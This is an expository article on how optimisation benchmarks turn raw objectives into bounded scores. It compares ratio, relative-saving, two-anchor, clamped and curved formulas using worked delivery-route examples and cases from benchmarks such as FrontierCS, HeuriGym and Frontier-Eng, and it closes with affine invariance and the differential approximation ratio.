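# Scoring open-ended optimisation against a baseline: how the scores are built and what they reward

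## Why an objective without a fixed range is turned into a score

Baseline-normalised scoring is a way to grade solutions to optimisation problems, which ask for the best of many possible answers, such as the shortest delivery route or the most valuable load for a bag. The quantity being optimised often has no natural limit that a grader could treat as full marks. Designers of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) therefore measure each answer against one or two solutions they already have and convert the result into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Several conversions are common, and they can give the same solution very different scores.

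### The basic terms

Suppose a courier company has a depot, a van and a list of customers. The *objective* is the raw quantity the company wants to minimise or maximise, in its own units. Here the company wants to minimise the distance the van drives. An *instance* is one concrete problem to solve, such as the depot, the map and today's list of customers. Tomorrow's list gives another instance of the same problem.

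A solution is *feasible* when it satisfies all the constraints of the instance, whatever its quality. A delivery plan might have to serve every customer, start and end at the depot, and never load a van beyond its capacity. A plan can meet all these constraints and still be very bad, for example by sending the van back to the depot after every parcel. Evaluation software usually reports feasibility and quality separately. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, each evaluator returns a yes-or-no verdict on feasibility and a number for quality, and the number is meaningful only if the verdict is yes.

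The objective still has no fixed range. Distance has no upper limit, because the van can always take another detour. Its lower limit is the length of the shortest feasible route (the *optimum*), which the company usually does not know. A 200-kilometre route may be excellent for one list of customers and wasteful for another, so the distance alone does not show how good a route is.

It helps to compare a route with another one, and the easiest one to produce comes from a *greedy heuristic*, a fast method that takes the locally best step each time and never revises it. For deliveries, the obvious version always drives to the nearest customer not yet served. Suppose the depot is on a straight road, with customers 1 kilometre east, 2 kilometres west and 5 kilometres east. The greedy van drives 1 kilometre to the first customer. From there the western customer is 3 kilometres away and the far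 eastern one is 4, so the van turns back west, then drives 7 kilometres to the last customer and 5 home, for a total of 16. A driver who serves both eastern customers before the western one covers 14. The greedy route is 2 kilometres longer because the van turned west for the nearer customer at its second step instead of continuing east.

A *baseline* is a simple solution, often a greedy one, whose objective value marks the low anchor of a score. A *reference* is a strong solution, such as a human expert's or the best known, whose value marks the high anchor. The optimum would be the natural reference if it were available.

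### Why the optimum is usually unknown

With three customers, a dispatcher can compare every route by hand, but route planning in general is NP-hard. A fast method for solving every instance of an NP-hard problem would also yield a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, was still open in June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) raised the prospect of an AI-generated proof.

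NP-hardness describes how the work grows over all instances of a problem as they get larger. It does not mean that any particular instance is impossible to solve exactly. The travelling salesman problem is the simplest form of route planning, in which one traveller needs the shortest round trip through a list of stops. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, William Cook objects to the popular reading that nobody can solve realistic examples exactly. He and three colleagues have since solved one with 81,998 stops. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents their round trip, which takes about 178 days on foot, and a proof that no other order of stops would save even one second of the estimated walking time.

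For that proof, the team used one program to find an extremely good tour and another to establish a lower limit on the length of any tour. They could not check every tour, because the number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The second program starts from an easier problem, in which half the traveller can take one road and half another. The best answer to this problem is never longer than the best real tour, so it gives a lower limit. The program then adds restrictions to rule out answers that aren't real tours, which raises the limit. When the limit equals the length of the tour the first program found, that tour is optimal.

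For delivery problems with several vans and load limits, this kind of proof is hard to obtain even at much smaller sizes. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's main test set, which dates from 2014 and has 100 instances of 100 to 1,000 customers each. Only 61 have a proven optimum. For the other 39, researchers use the best-known solution, which is the lowest-cost feasible plan anyone has submitted to CVRPLib, the public repository for these problems.

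How far such a plan lies from the optimum is a matter of judgement. Queiroga and colleagues report a wide belief that most of the 39 are optimal and that the rest are within 0.01% of the optimum, partly because nobody had improved one since June 2021. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) has since recorded a better solution to one of them, a 766-point instance, on 22 November 2026. This small improvement does not overturn the estimate, but it shows that a plan can go five years without improvement and still not be optimal.

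Best-known solutions change much more often on larger instances. Queiroga and colleagues built a second set with 1,000 to 10,000 customers per instance and ran each method for 120 hours of processor time on each one to obtain good starting solutions. They then opened a 30-day competition, in which teams submitted 1,932 improvements. For one instance with more than 8,000 customers, the cost fell from 3,358,731 at the start to 3,353,305 at the end of the competition, and CVRPLib listed 3,352,570 on 20 November 2026. The whole decline is under 0.2%, which would hardly matter to a score that separates good plans from poor ones but could matter a good deal to one that has to separate two very good plans. A plan that matched the reference in January would have fallen short of it by November, even if the plan itself had not changed.

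### Why raw values cannot be averaged

Benchmark designers could publish the raw objective if there were only one instance, but most benchmarks have many tasks, and readers want one figure for each system. The raw results in *Frontier-Eng* are in different units, including megabits per second for encryption code, time units for factory schedules and kilograms for steel structures.

When raw results are averaged across tasks, the ranking can depend on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with the quality of the work. In an invented example, two systems each complete three tasks, and lower is better on all of them. The first system designs a beam of 500 kilograms, writes a program that runs in 40 seconds and finds a purchasing plan that costs 120 euros. The second system's results are 520 kilograms, 20 seconds and 110 euros. The averages are 220 and about 217, so the second system leads.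 If the beams are recorded in grams instead, the averages become 166,720 and about 173,377, and the first system leads.

Even when all instances share a unit, the largest can dominate a raw average. The large delivery instances of Queiroga and colleagues all use the same measure of distance, but the best-known total distances at the end of the competition ranged from 31,083 to 4,076,936. One per cent of the largest is about 40,800, which is more than the whole of the smallest. A method could therefore double the distance on the smallest instance, shorten it by one per cent on the largest, and still improve its raw average.

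One remedy is to rank the systems and discard the raw values. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) takes 40 tasks from a programming contest whose problems have no known exact solution. It ranks each AI system among the human contestants on each task, then converts the rank into a performance figure that typically lies between 0 and 3,500. *Frontier-Eng* uses each system's average rank across its tasks. Ranks need no units or reference solution, but, as *Frontier-Eng* acknowledges, they give a win by a negligible margin the same credit as a win by a large one. They also depend on who else took part, so a system's rank can fall because a competitor improved.

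Normalisation keeps some of the information about margins. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare search methods in five domains, including chip design, database tuning and molecular design. Because the domains use different scales, they convert every objective value to a normalised quality before averaging. This lets them report that a language model with tools and a workspace scored on average 30.3% higher across the five domains than the same model proposing solutions directly.

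*Frontier-Eng* states that no single normalisation can put all its tasks on a common absolute scale "without strong assumptions", which seems right. Averaging two normalised scores assumes that 0.1 on one task is worth as much as 0.1 on the other. That equivalence comes from the formula and the solutions the designer picked as anchors, not from the objectives themselves.

### What a bounded score is for

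The most visible use of a bounded score is to compare systems, which is the purpose of averaging scores. A second use is to set a pass mark. A designer can set one rule for a whole benchmark, such as "at least 0.5 on every task", whereas a threshold in raw units would need a separate figure for each instance. A third use is to train a learning system, which can be trained to increase a number called its *reward*. A score in a known range is a convenient reward.

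A formula that suits one of these uses may be a bad choice for another. Scores used for comparison must put results in the right order, and if anyone averages them, the distances between them must also be meaningful. A pass mark needs accuracy only near the threshold. A reward must reflect the improvements the designer wants the system to look for, including small ones early on, when most of its attempts are poor.

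### One route, three scores

The differences are easiest to see on a single instance. On Route A, the greedy tour has an objective value of 125, the reference tour 100 and a submitted tour 110, where lower is better. The values may be in kilometres, minutes or euros, as long as all three use the same unit.

One grader divides the reference cost by the submission's cost, which gives 100/110, or 0.91. This is a *ratio score*. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison, in which a submission scores 1 if it matches the reference and more than 1 if it beats it.

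Another grader computes the share of the baseline's cost that the submission saved. The saving is 125 − 110 = 15, so the share is 15/125 = 0.12. A data-centre task in *Frontier-Eng* builds its score from the fractions of carbon emissions and water use that a control policy saves relative to a policy that does nothing.

A third grading method measures how much of the distance between the two anchors the submission has covered. The greedy tour and the reference are 25 apart, and the submission has covered 15 of that, so it scores 15/25, or 0.60. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses this *two-anchor score* for several of its computer science problems.

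The three figures describe the same tour, and the arithmetic is correct in each. They differ because each formula places 0 and 1 somewhere else, as the scores of the two anchor tours make plain:

| Tour on Route A | Cost | Reference divided by cost | Saving as a share of the baseline | Share of the distance from baseline to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 125 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
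| Submission | 110 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Reference | 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

Under the first formula, the greedy tour earns 0.80, so the submission's 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds. Under the second, the reference earns only 0.20, and a tour would have to cost nothing to earn 1. A reader who took the submission's 0.12 for a mark out of 1 would think it had nearly failed, although it made 60% of the saving that the reference makes. The third formula gives the anchors the marks most people would expect, but it doesn't show how much money or fuel separates them.

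The scores also change by different amounts when the cost falls further. If the submitter cuts the cost from 110 to 105, the first score rises by about 0.04, the second by exactly 0.04 and the third by 0.20, so the same improvement looks large on the third score and modest on the other two.

On Route B, the greedy tour has an objective value of 104 and the reference again has 100. The greedy method therefore leaves 25 units to save on Route A but only 4 on Route B. Any formula that scores a benchmark containing both routes sets the value of a unit saved on each, even if its designer didn't consider the matter. Which differences in the objective does each score reward, and which does it hide?

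## The formulas that map an objective into the range 0 to 1

The *slope* of a formula is how much the score changes when the objective changes by one unit. Under the two-anchor score, saving one unit adds 0.04 on Route A, where the anchors are 25 apart, and 0.25 on Route B, where they are 4 apart. If the score is instead the submission's saving as a fraction of the baseline's objective value, saving one unit adds 0.008 on Route A and just under 0.010 on Route B. If a designer averages the two routes, a unit saved on Route B therefore counts about six times as much as one saved on Route A under the first formula, but only about 1.2 times as much under the second.

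Besides the slope, it helps to know how each formula scores the baseline, the reference, and solutions worse than the baseline or better than the reference.

### Ratio scores

The ratio score divides the reference's value by the submission's when the objective is minimised, as on Route A, and the submission's value by the reference's when it is maximised. The reference scores 1 in both cases, but the baseline's score depends on the instance. The greedy tour, for example, scores 0.80 on Route A and 0.96 on Route B. Solutions between the greedy tour and the reference in quality therefore fall in the top 0.20 of the scale on Route A and the top 0.04 on Route B, and the rest of the scale is for solutions worse than greedy.

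The slope differs between maximising a value and minimising a cost. If the reference packs a bag worth 100, each extra unit of value adds 0.01 to the score, whether the bag is nearly empty or nearly as good as the reference. For a cost, the slope changes because the cost is in the denominator. On Route A, a cut from 125 to 124 adds about 0.006 and a cut from 101 to 100 adds about 0.010, while a cut from 1,000 to 999 adds only 0.0001. Even a terrible route scores above 0. The score also depends on where the objective's zero lies, since adding the same fixed charge to every cost moves every ratio closer to 1.

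The three factory-scheduling tasks in *Frontier-Eng* use a capped ratio. A program assigns the steps of many jobs to machines, and the objective is the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. The score is 100 times a target makespan divided by the achieved one, with a maximum of 100. Where the target is a proven optimum, the cap has no effect, because no valid schedule can be shorter. For some instances, the target is only the best known makespan, so a schedule that beat it would score 100, the same as one that matched it.

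*HeuriGym* (2025) also measures quality by a capped ratio. Language models write programs for nine problems, such as planning airline crews' trips and routing wires on a chip, with 218 instances in total. For each instance with a feasible solution, the evaluator divides the cost of an expert's solution by the cost of the program's solution and caps the result at 1. *Quality* is the mean of these capped ratios. A program that matches the expert on one instance and costs twice as much on another has a quality of 0.75. If its cost on the first instance fell to 20% below the expert's, its quality would still be 0.75. Without the cap, an option *HeuriGym* mentions, it would rise to 0.875.

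Because this mean leaves out infeasible solutions, *HeuriGym* also computes the *yield*, the share of instances with a feasible solution. The two figures are then combined in the Quality-Yield Index:

2 × quality × yield / (quality + yield)

This is the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller of two numbers than the ordinary average does. A program with a quality of 1 and a yield of 0.5 has an index of 0.67, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. The designers present the harmonic mean as a penalty for imbalance. The index is still more lenient than the simpler rule of counting every infeasible solution as 0 and averaging over all instances, which would give this program 0.50.

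The index can even be higher for a failure than for a very poor success. Suppose a program has a quality of 0.9 on nine instances, and on a tenth its only plan costs twenty times as much as the expert's. With that plan, its quality is 0.815, its yield is 1 and its index is 0.898. Without the plan, all three are 0.9. Finding the plan therefore lowers the index slightly, even though a solved instance should raise it.

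The best model in the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an index of 0.62. *HeuriGym* describes its solutions as about 60% as effective as the experts', but the index alone cannot establish this, because a program that matched the expert on 45% of the instances of every problem and failed on the rest would also score 0.62. Failures did lower the model's score, since it found feasible solutions to only 65% of the instances within ten rounds of feedback.

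### Relative saving over the baseline

The relative saving, (baseline − cost) / baseline or equivalently 1 − cost/baseline, measures the share of the baseline's cost that a solution saves, without using a reference solution in the calculation. The reference solution's own score therefore varies between problems, from 0.20 on Route A to about 0.04 on Route B.

Mang and colleagues use this formula for a task in which a system speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The score is 100 times the share of the baseline's run time saved. A kernel that runs twice as fast as the baseline scores 50, one four times as fast scores 75, and one ten times as fast scores 90. Each millisecond saved adds the same number of points, but each doubling of speed adds half as many points as the one before. The formula has no lower limit, so a kernel that took twice as long as the baseline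 would score −100.

A formula can be linear in one measure of performance and curved in another. Let *x* be the relative gain in speed over the baseline, so a kernel running at three times the baseline's speed has *x* = 2. The fraction of the baseline's running time saved is *x*/(1 + *x*), or 2/3 for this kernel. This saving is linear in running time but curved in speed, and its formula is one of the curved maps that designers use to bring an unlimited quantity into the range from 0 to 1.

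For a value to maximise, the corresponding formula is (value − baseline) / baseline, and the score has no upper limit. If the greedy baseline packs a bag worth 80, a bag worth 100 scores 0.25 and a bag worth 200 scores 1.5. To keep the score between 0 and 1, the designer has to add a cap or a curved map.

### Two-anchor scores and the clamp

The two-anchor score is (baseline − cost) / (baseline − reference) for a cost and (value − baseline) / (reference − baseline) for a value. Unlike the ratio score and the relative saving, it always gives the baseline 0 and the reference 1, whatever the instance. Each unit of improvement raises the score by the same amount, 1 divided by the gap between the baseline and the reference.

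Without further rules, the line continues past both anchors. On Route A, a tour of 130 would score −0.20 and a tour of 95 would score 1.20. *Clamping* a score means replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The slope outside the anchors is then zero, which can change how much risk a competitor should take near the anchors.

In Treasure Packing, a task from the *FrontierCS* benchmark, a program fills a bag from 12 categories of treasure. Each category has its own value, mass, volume and supply, and the bag has limits on total mass and total volume. The score is

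100 × clamp((value − baseline) / (reference − baseline))

The baseline comes from a simple greedy algorithm, and the reference is an improved version of the program that won the task's original contest. The winning approach combines greedy and random choices and keeps improving the load until its one second of running time ends. A program written by the language model GPT-5 started with a greedy load, refined it with a more systematic search and scored 74.

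Suppose the greedy load is worth 900,000 and the reference load 1,000,000. A score of 74 then means the program's load is worth 974,000, which would get 97 out of 100 under a ratio score. If the greedy load were worth 990,000 instead, a score of 74 would mean a load worth 997,400. The score measures how much of the gap between the two anchors the program closed, but readers need the anchors' values to work out how much treasure it left behind.

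In Permutation Guess, another task in the benchmark, the objective is the number of proposals a program needs to find a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, and lower is better. After each proposed sequence, the program receives only the number of correct positions. The baseline, a simple binary search, needs about 10,000 proposals, and the human expert's method needs about 6,000, so every 40 proposals saved add one point. A program that needs 7,000 proposals scores 75, and one that needs 5,000 scores 100, the same as the expert.

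The anchors do not have to be solutions to the particular instance. In World Map, a program draws a map on a square grid so that certain pairs of countries touch and no others do. The aim is to use the smallest grid. Mang and colleagues divide the width of the grid by the number of countries to get a ratio *R*, and the score is

100 × clamp((6 − *R*) / (6 − 1.5))

The low anchor is 6 for every map. The high anchor, 1.5, is the ratio that the only known general method achieves on all inputs. On an example with 5 countries, GPT-5's program produced a grid 15 cells wide, so *R* is 15/5 = 3 and the score is (6 − 3)/(6 − 1.5), or 67 points. The human expert's grid is 7 cells wide. Its ratio of 1.4 is slightly better than the high anchor, so the formula gives 102, which is clamped to 100.

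GPT-5's grid is more than twice as wide as the expert's but still scores 67 out of 100, because the low anchor for this map corresponds to a grid 30 cells wide. Dividing the expert's width by GPT-5's would give a score of 47. The 67 mainly reflects how much narrower GPT-5's grid is than the very wasteful one at the low anchor.

Labels in a formula can mislead readers about which anchor is which. One database task is scored on recall, the share of searches that return the right match. Mang and colleagues use the label "base" for the high anchor, which is the recall of a strong human design. The low anchor is the minimum recall the task accepts.

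### Formulas made of several pieces

A designer may want the score to have one slope below the reference's quality and another above it. In Square Packing, a program fits a given number of squares with sides of length 1, which it may tilt, into the smallest square container it can. The baseline packs the squares in straight rows, which for 10 squares needs a container with a side of 4. The best human packing has a side of 3.707. No container can have a side below the square root of 10, about 3.162, because its area would be less than the squares' total area.

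A packing with a side of 4 or more scores 0. Between the baseline and the reference, the score is

1 + 94 × min(1, 1.1 × share of the distance covered)

Because of the factor 1.1, a program earns all 95 points after covering 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the distance to the human packing, instead of having to match it. For 10 squares, this happens at a side of about 3.734. Reducing the side from there to 3.707 earns nothing, although it may be the hardest part of the task. The factor makes sense if the designers want to treat a near match as a match, but the score then cannot distinguish the two.

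Below 3.707, the formula awards up to 5 more points for the distance from the human packing to the lower limit, again with the factor 1.1. Cutting the side by 0.01 earns about 0.1 points in this range, compared with about 3.5 points on the way from 4 to 3.734. Mang and colleagues put the human packing at 95 to leave room for better solutions. They describe the human packing of 10 squares as minimal, however, so a perfect answer on this instance earns 95.

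The pieces of the formula can also overlap when the baseline and the reference coincide. Two squares need a container with a side of 2, which the baseline already achieves by packing them in a row. Under the printed conditions, this packing qualifies for 95 points because it matches the reference, and for 0 because it does not improve on the baseline. An evaluator that checks the conditions in the printed order would award 95.

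A related difficulty is that any two-anchor formula divides by zero when the baseline equals the reference. Symbolic Regression has an explicit rule for this case. The task is to find a short mathematical expression that fits a set of data. The objective is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual values. The baseline is the best linear fit, and the reference is an expression supplied with the task. If both have the same error on an instance, a submission scores 100 on that instance when its error is no larger than theirs and 0 otherwise.

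The same task has a second objective, simplicity. After clamping the accuracy score, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.99 for each unit of complexity above the reference's. In one example, the human expert's expression has a complexity of 12 and GPT-5's has 19. If the human's expression is the reference, the seven extra units reduce GPT-5's score by about 7%. Because the clamp comes first, a submission cannot make up for extra complexity by being more accurate than the reference.

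The scoring formula for the poker task in *FrontierCS* has several straight segments with different slopes. It converts a program's average profit per hand against a fixed opponent into points. A program gets nothing for a profit of 8 chips or less, about 13 to 14 points for each chip between 8 and 14, and 3 points for each chip between 14 and 20, where the score reaches 100. GPT-5 scored 25 and a simple human strategy scored 54. By this formula, those scores correspond to profits of about 9.9 and 12 chips per hand. The human strategy made roughly a fifth more profit but got more than twice the points, largely because the scale starts at 8 chips.

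### Curved maps

A curved map changes the slope gradually. On Route A, a logarithmic version of the two-anchor score is log(125/cost) / log(125/100). The greedy tour still scores 0 and the reference 1, but the submission at 110 scores 0.57 instead of 0.60. Each 1% cut in cost adds the same amount to the score, whatever the starting cost. This suits objectives that range over several powers of ten, such as run times, where a straight line would give nearly all the credit to the first large improvement.

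A designer can also apply a curve to the two-anchor score. Taking the square root raises low scores by the largest factor, so 0.01 becomes 0.10, while the submission's 0.60 becomes 0.77. The map *x*/(1 + *x*) keeps any positive score below 1, so it needs no cap. It turns the reference's score of 1 into 0.5 and gives 0.67 to a submission with twice the reference's improvement. Better solutions still score higher, but each equal improvement adds less than the one before.

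Mang and colleagues use an exponential curve in a security task that asks a system for a short input that triggers a known bug in a program. Any input that works earns 60 points, plus a bonus of up to 40 for being short. The bonus halves each time the input's length grows by the length of a known working example. An input as long as the example therefore scores 80, one half as long scores 88 and one five times as long scores 61. In one case, the human expert's input was 79 bytes and GPT-5's was 577. If the known example were also 79 bytes, GPT-5's input would score just over 60. It could be several times longer and lose less than a point, so the formula mostly distinguishes between short inputs.

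Mang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierCS 2*, use a logarithm to give speed a small and slowly changing weight. In this later benchmark, a system rebuilds a part deleted from a published research program, and the authors' original code is the reference. One task, KV Compaction, concerns the cache in which a language model stores what it has processed of a text. The system writes code to shrink the cache, and the model then answers questions about the text. For each of 24 articles, the score is the share of correct answers multiplied by a speed factor:

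speed factor = 0.75 + 0.25*e*, where *e* = clamp(0.5 + log10(speedup) / 6)

The speedup is relative to the human reference, with a discount if the submission's cache is larger. At equal speed, the logarithm is 0, *e* is 0.5 and the factor is 0.875. A tenfold speedup raises *e* by one sixth, to 0.667, and the factor to 0.917. The factor reaches its maximum of 1 when the code is a thousand times as fast as the reference, and its minimum of 0.75 when the code is a thousand times slower. Between those limits, each doubling of speed adds about 0.0125 to the factor.

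The formula also fixes how much accuracy a system can give up for speed. A tenfold speedup offsets a fall in the share of correct answers from 84% to about 80%, an exchange that a user who needs reliable answers might reject. The benchmark has a separate pass rule, which requires a submission to meet a threshold on every metric and every workload. Mang and colleagues found that, across all the benchmark's tasks, most submissions that outscored the reference failed this rule.

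In KV Compaction, the reference can score at most 87.5 out of 100, even with every answer correct, because its speedup over itself is 1. To compare systems across tasks, Mang and colleagues subtract the reference's score from each submission's score, so a tie with the reference becomes 0.

The data-centre task in *Frontier-Eng* has a much steeper curve near its baseline. A control policy decides when to run computing jobs, how much to cool the building and when to use a battery. With savings again relative to a policy that does nothing, the score in each of four scenarios is

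max(0, 100 × √(0.85 × carbon saving + 0.15 × water saving) − 5 × dropped jobs − 0.5 × overdue jobs)

The final score is the average of the four. If a policy saves 1% of both carbon and water and completes every job on time, the expression under the root is 0.01 and the score is 10. Raising the savings from 1% to 2% adds about 4 points, while raising them from 25% to 26% adds only 1.

*Frontier-Eng* explains that the root compresses large improvements to discourage aggressive strategies that sacrifice service. It does so for policies that already save a lot. At a saving of 25%, a policy that drops one more job has to save a further 5.25 percentage points to recover the 5 points it loses. Near the baseline the root has the opposite effect, because a saving of only 0.25% offsets the penalty for a dropped job. A designer who wanted to protect service throughout could limit dropped jobs or increase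 the penalty.

The formula is also undefined when the weighted saving is negative. Consider a policy that cuts carbon emissions by 1% but raises water use by 10%. The expression under the root is 0.0085 − 0.015, which is negative and so has no real square root. The printed formula replaces negative results with 0 only after taking the root, so it gives this policy no score. A program that implemented the formula literally with Python's standard square-root function would stop with an error. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing a negative weighted saving with 0 before taking the root.

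### The families side by side

In the table, *b* is the baseline's objective value and *r* is the reference's. A submission's objective value is *c* when the goal is to minimise and *v* when it is to maximise. In the last two rows, *x* is the two-anchor score, and their formulas apply only when *x* is not negative. The final column gives the submission's score on Route A, where *b* = 125, *r* = 100 and *c* = 110.

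| Family | Minimising | Maximising | Baseline scores | Reference scores | Slope | Route A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio score | *r*/*c* | *v*/*r* | *r*/*b* (minimising) or *b*/*r* (maximising) | 1 | Minimising: steeper as the cost falls. Maximising: constant, 1/*r* | 0.91 |
| Relative saving or gain | (*b* − *c*)/*b* | (*v* − *b*)/*b* | 0 | (*b* − *r*)/*b* or (*r* − *b*)/*b* | Constant, 1/*b* | 0.12 |
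| Two-anchor score | (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *r*) | (*v* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*) | 0 | 1 | Constant, 1 divided by the gap between the anchors | 0.60 |
| Clamped two-anchor score | clamp((*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *r*)) | clamp((*v* − *b*)/(*r* − *b*)) | 0 | 1 | Constant between the anchors, zero outside them | 0.60 |
| Logarithm | log(*b*/*c*)/log(*b*/*r*) | log(*v*/*b*)/log(*r*/*b*) | 0 | 1 | The same for every equal percentage change | 0.57 |
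| Square root | √*x* | √*x* | 0 | 1 | Extremely steep at the baseline, then flatter | 0.77 |
| *x*/(1 + *x*) | *x*/(1 + *x*) | *x*/(1 + *x*) | 0 | 0.5 | A quarter as steep at the reference as at the baseline | 0.38 |

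## Why adding a constant to the objective changes a ratio score

Suppose the objective on Route A is a cost in euros, and the depot starts charging a fixed fee of 900 euros for every tour. The greedy tour now costs 1,025 euros, the submission 1,010 and the reference 1,000. The van drives the same routes, and the submission still costs 10 euros more than the reference, but its ratio score rises from 0.91 (100/110) to 0.99 (1,000/1,010).

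The company could also take costs out. If 90 euros of the original cost are wages that it pays whichever route the van takes, subtracting them would lower the ratio score to 10/20, or 0.50.

| Constant added to every cost | Greedy | Submission | Reference | Ratio score | Relative saving | Two-anchor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 125 | 110 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
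| +900 | 1,025 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.60 |

By adding a suitable constant, a designer can move the submission's ratio score to any value between 0 and 1 without changing any route. The relative saving also changes, because it too divides by a cost that includes the constant. The two-anchor score stays at 0.60 because it uses only differences between costs.

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects. It divides each feasible result by the result a human expert delivered to the client, or, for costs, divides the expert's result by the model's. On two tasks the objective is a financial return, which can be negative, so the paper adds 1 to each return before dividing. If the expert earned 10% and a model earned 5%, the ratio of the returns would be 0.50, but the ratio after adding 1 is 1.05/1.10, or 0.95. If this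 happened on both tasks, the added constant would raise the model's average over all 31 by about 0.03, which is about twice the 0.015 gap between the two best models in the main results.

### The proof for the two-anchor score

Let *b*, *r* and *s* be the objective values of the baseline, the reference and the submission. The two-anchor score is (*b* − *s*)/(*b* − *r*), whether the objective is a cost or a value. Now multiply every objective value by a constant *m*, which may be any number except 0, and add a constant *k*:

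((*mb* + *k*) − (*ms* + *k*)) / ((*mb* + *k*) − (*mr* + *k*)) = *m*(*b* − *s*) / (*m*(*b* − *r*)) = (*b* − *s*)/(*b* − *r*)

The added constant cancels within each difference, and the multiplier cancels in the division. This kind of change is called an *affine transformation*. With *m* = 100, it converts euros to cents. With *m* = −1, it turns a cost to minimise into a value to maximise without changing the score.

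An evaluator who adds the depot fee to the submission's cost must also add it to the anchors. With the old anchors, the score would be (125 − 1,010)/25, or −35.4, which a clamp would raise to 0.

Fasano, Piermarini and Roma (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*, establish the same invariance for a tool that compares optimisation programs. Their low anchor is the objective value at the programs' shared starting point, and their high anchor is the best value any program finds. They count the problems on which a program's remaining distance to the best value is at most a chosen fraction of the distance between the anchors. A fraction of 0.1 corresponds to a two-anchor score of at least 0.9.

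### What a measure of quality should satisfy

The customary measure in optimisation research is the percentage error, the excess over the optimum divided by the optimum. Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, objected to it for problems in which every decision is a yes or a no, such as whether to pack an item, and defined properties that a proper measure should have. Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo, in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, summarise them:

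- A better solution gets a smaller number.
- An optimal solution gets 0.
- Corresponding solutions of equivalent instances get the same number.

The percentage error fails the last of these. Adding the depot fee changes neither the ranking of the routes nor the difference in cost between any two of them, so Route A with the fee counts as equivalent to Route A without it. But if the reference is optimal, the submission's error is 10% without the fee and 1% with it.

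Zemel proved that suitable measures exist for every class of these yes-or-no problems and are unique up to a monotone transformation. The properties therefore don't determine the spacing between scores, so a designer still has to choose between a straight line and a curve.

Gutin and colleagues measure the share of feasible solutions that are no better than the one found. In their example, five cities allow 12 tours, with lengths 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14. A greedy algorithm that finds the tour of length 7 does at least as well as 8 of the 12, counting its own, so its share is 0.67. Adding a constant to every length leaves the share unchanged because the tours stay in the same order. But the share doesn't show how much better one tour is than another, and a large instance has too many tours to list and count.

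### Independent sets and vertex covers

In the standard example, one solution gets two different ratio scores. Suppose a host has 100 possible guests, and some pairs of them refuse to share a room. A graph represents each guest as a point, called a vertex, and each quarrelling pair as a line between their vertices. An *independent set* is a group with no quarrelling pairs, so the host can invite everyone in it. A *vertex cover* is a group that includes at least one person from every quarrelling pair.

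If the invited guests form an independent set, the people left out form a vertex cover, because otherwise both members of some quarrelling pair would be at the party. Inviting as many people as possible is therefore the same problem as leaving out as few as possible.

Suppose the largest independent set in a group of 100 people has 40 members, and a program finds one with 20. Its ratio score is 20/40, or 0.50. The people left out of an independent set form a vertex cover, which should be as small as possible. The program's set leaves out 80 people and the largest set leaves out 60, so the same solution scores 60/80, or 0.75, when it is scored by its vertex cover.

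The two-anchor score removes the discrepancy if its low anchor is the worst feasible solution. The worst guest list is empty, so the program's independent set scores (0 − 20)/(0 − 40), or 0.50. The worst vertex cover contains all 100 people, so the program's cover scores (100 − 80)/(100 − 60), which is also 0.50. The number of people left out is always 100 minus the number invited, which is the affine transformation with *m* = −1 and *k* = 100.

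The discrepancy also affects which problems researchers regard as easy to approximate. For vertex covers, a simple method repeatedly picks a quarrelling pair with neither member in the cover yet and adds both. Any cover needs at least one person from each of these pairs, so the method's cover is at most twice the size of the smallest one, and its ratio score is at least 0.50. Demange and Paschos (1999) point out in *Asymptotic differential approximation ratio* that no fast method for independent sets can guarantee any fixed ratio unless P = NP.

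The guarantee for covers can be of little use. Ausiello and Paschos observe in *Differential approximation* (2005) that the pairs often include every vertex, in which case the method returns them all. In the party example, this cover would score 60/100, or 0.60, even though the host could invite no one.

### The differential ratio and z-approximation

Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure*, built a theory of approximation on the principle that such equivalent problems belong together. Its measure is the *differential ratio*:

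(worst − value) / (worst − optimum)

This is the two-anchor score with the worst feasible solution as the baseline and the optimum as the reference. Every feasible solution scores between 0 and 1, so clamping is unnecessary. Demange and Paschos take a ratio of 0.9 to mean that an algorithm behaves one tenth "like the most stupid algorithm" and nine tenths like the most intelligent one.

Ausiello and Paschos report a proof that no measure computed from the value and the optimum alone can be stable under affine transformations, so a stable score needs a third value, such as that of the worst solution. Route A shows why, if the reference is taken as the optimum. Multiplying every cost by 10 and subtracting 900 leaves the reference at 100 but moves the submission from 110 to 200. A stable score that used only these two numbers would have to give costs of 110 and 200 the same mark. Other multipliers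 extend the argument to every cost above 100, so all suboptimal tours would get the same mark.

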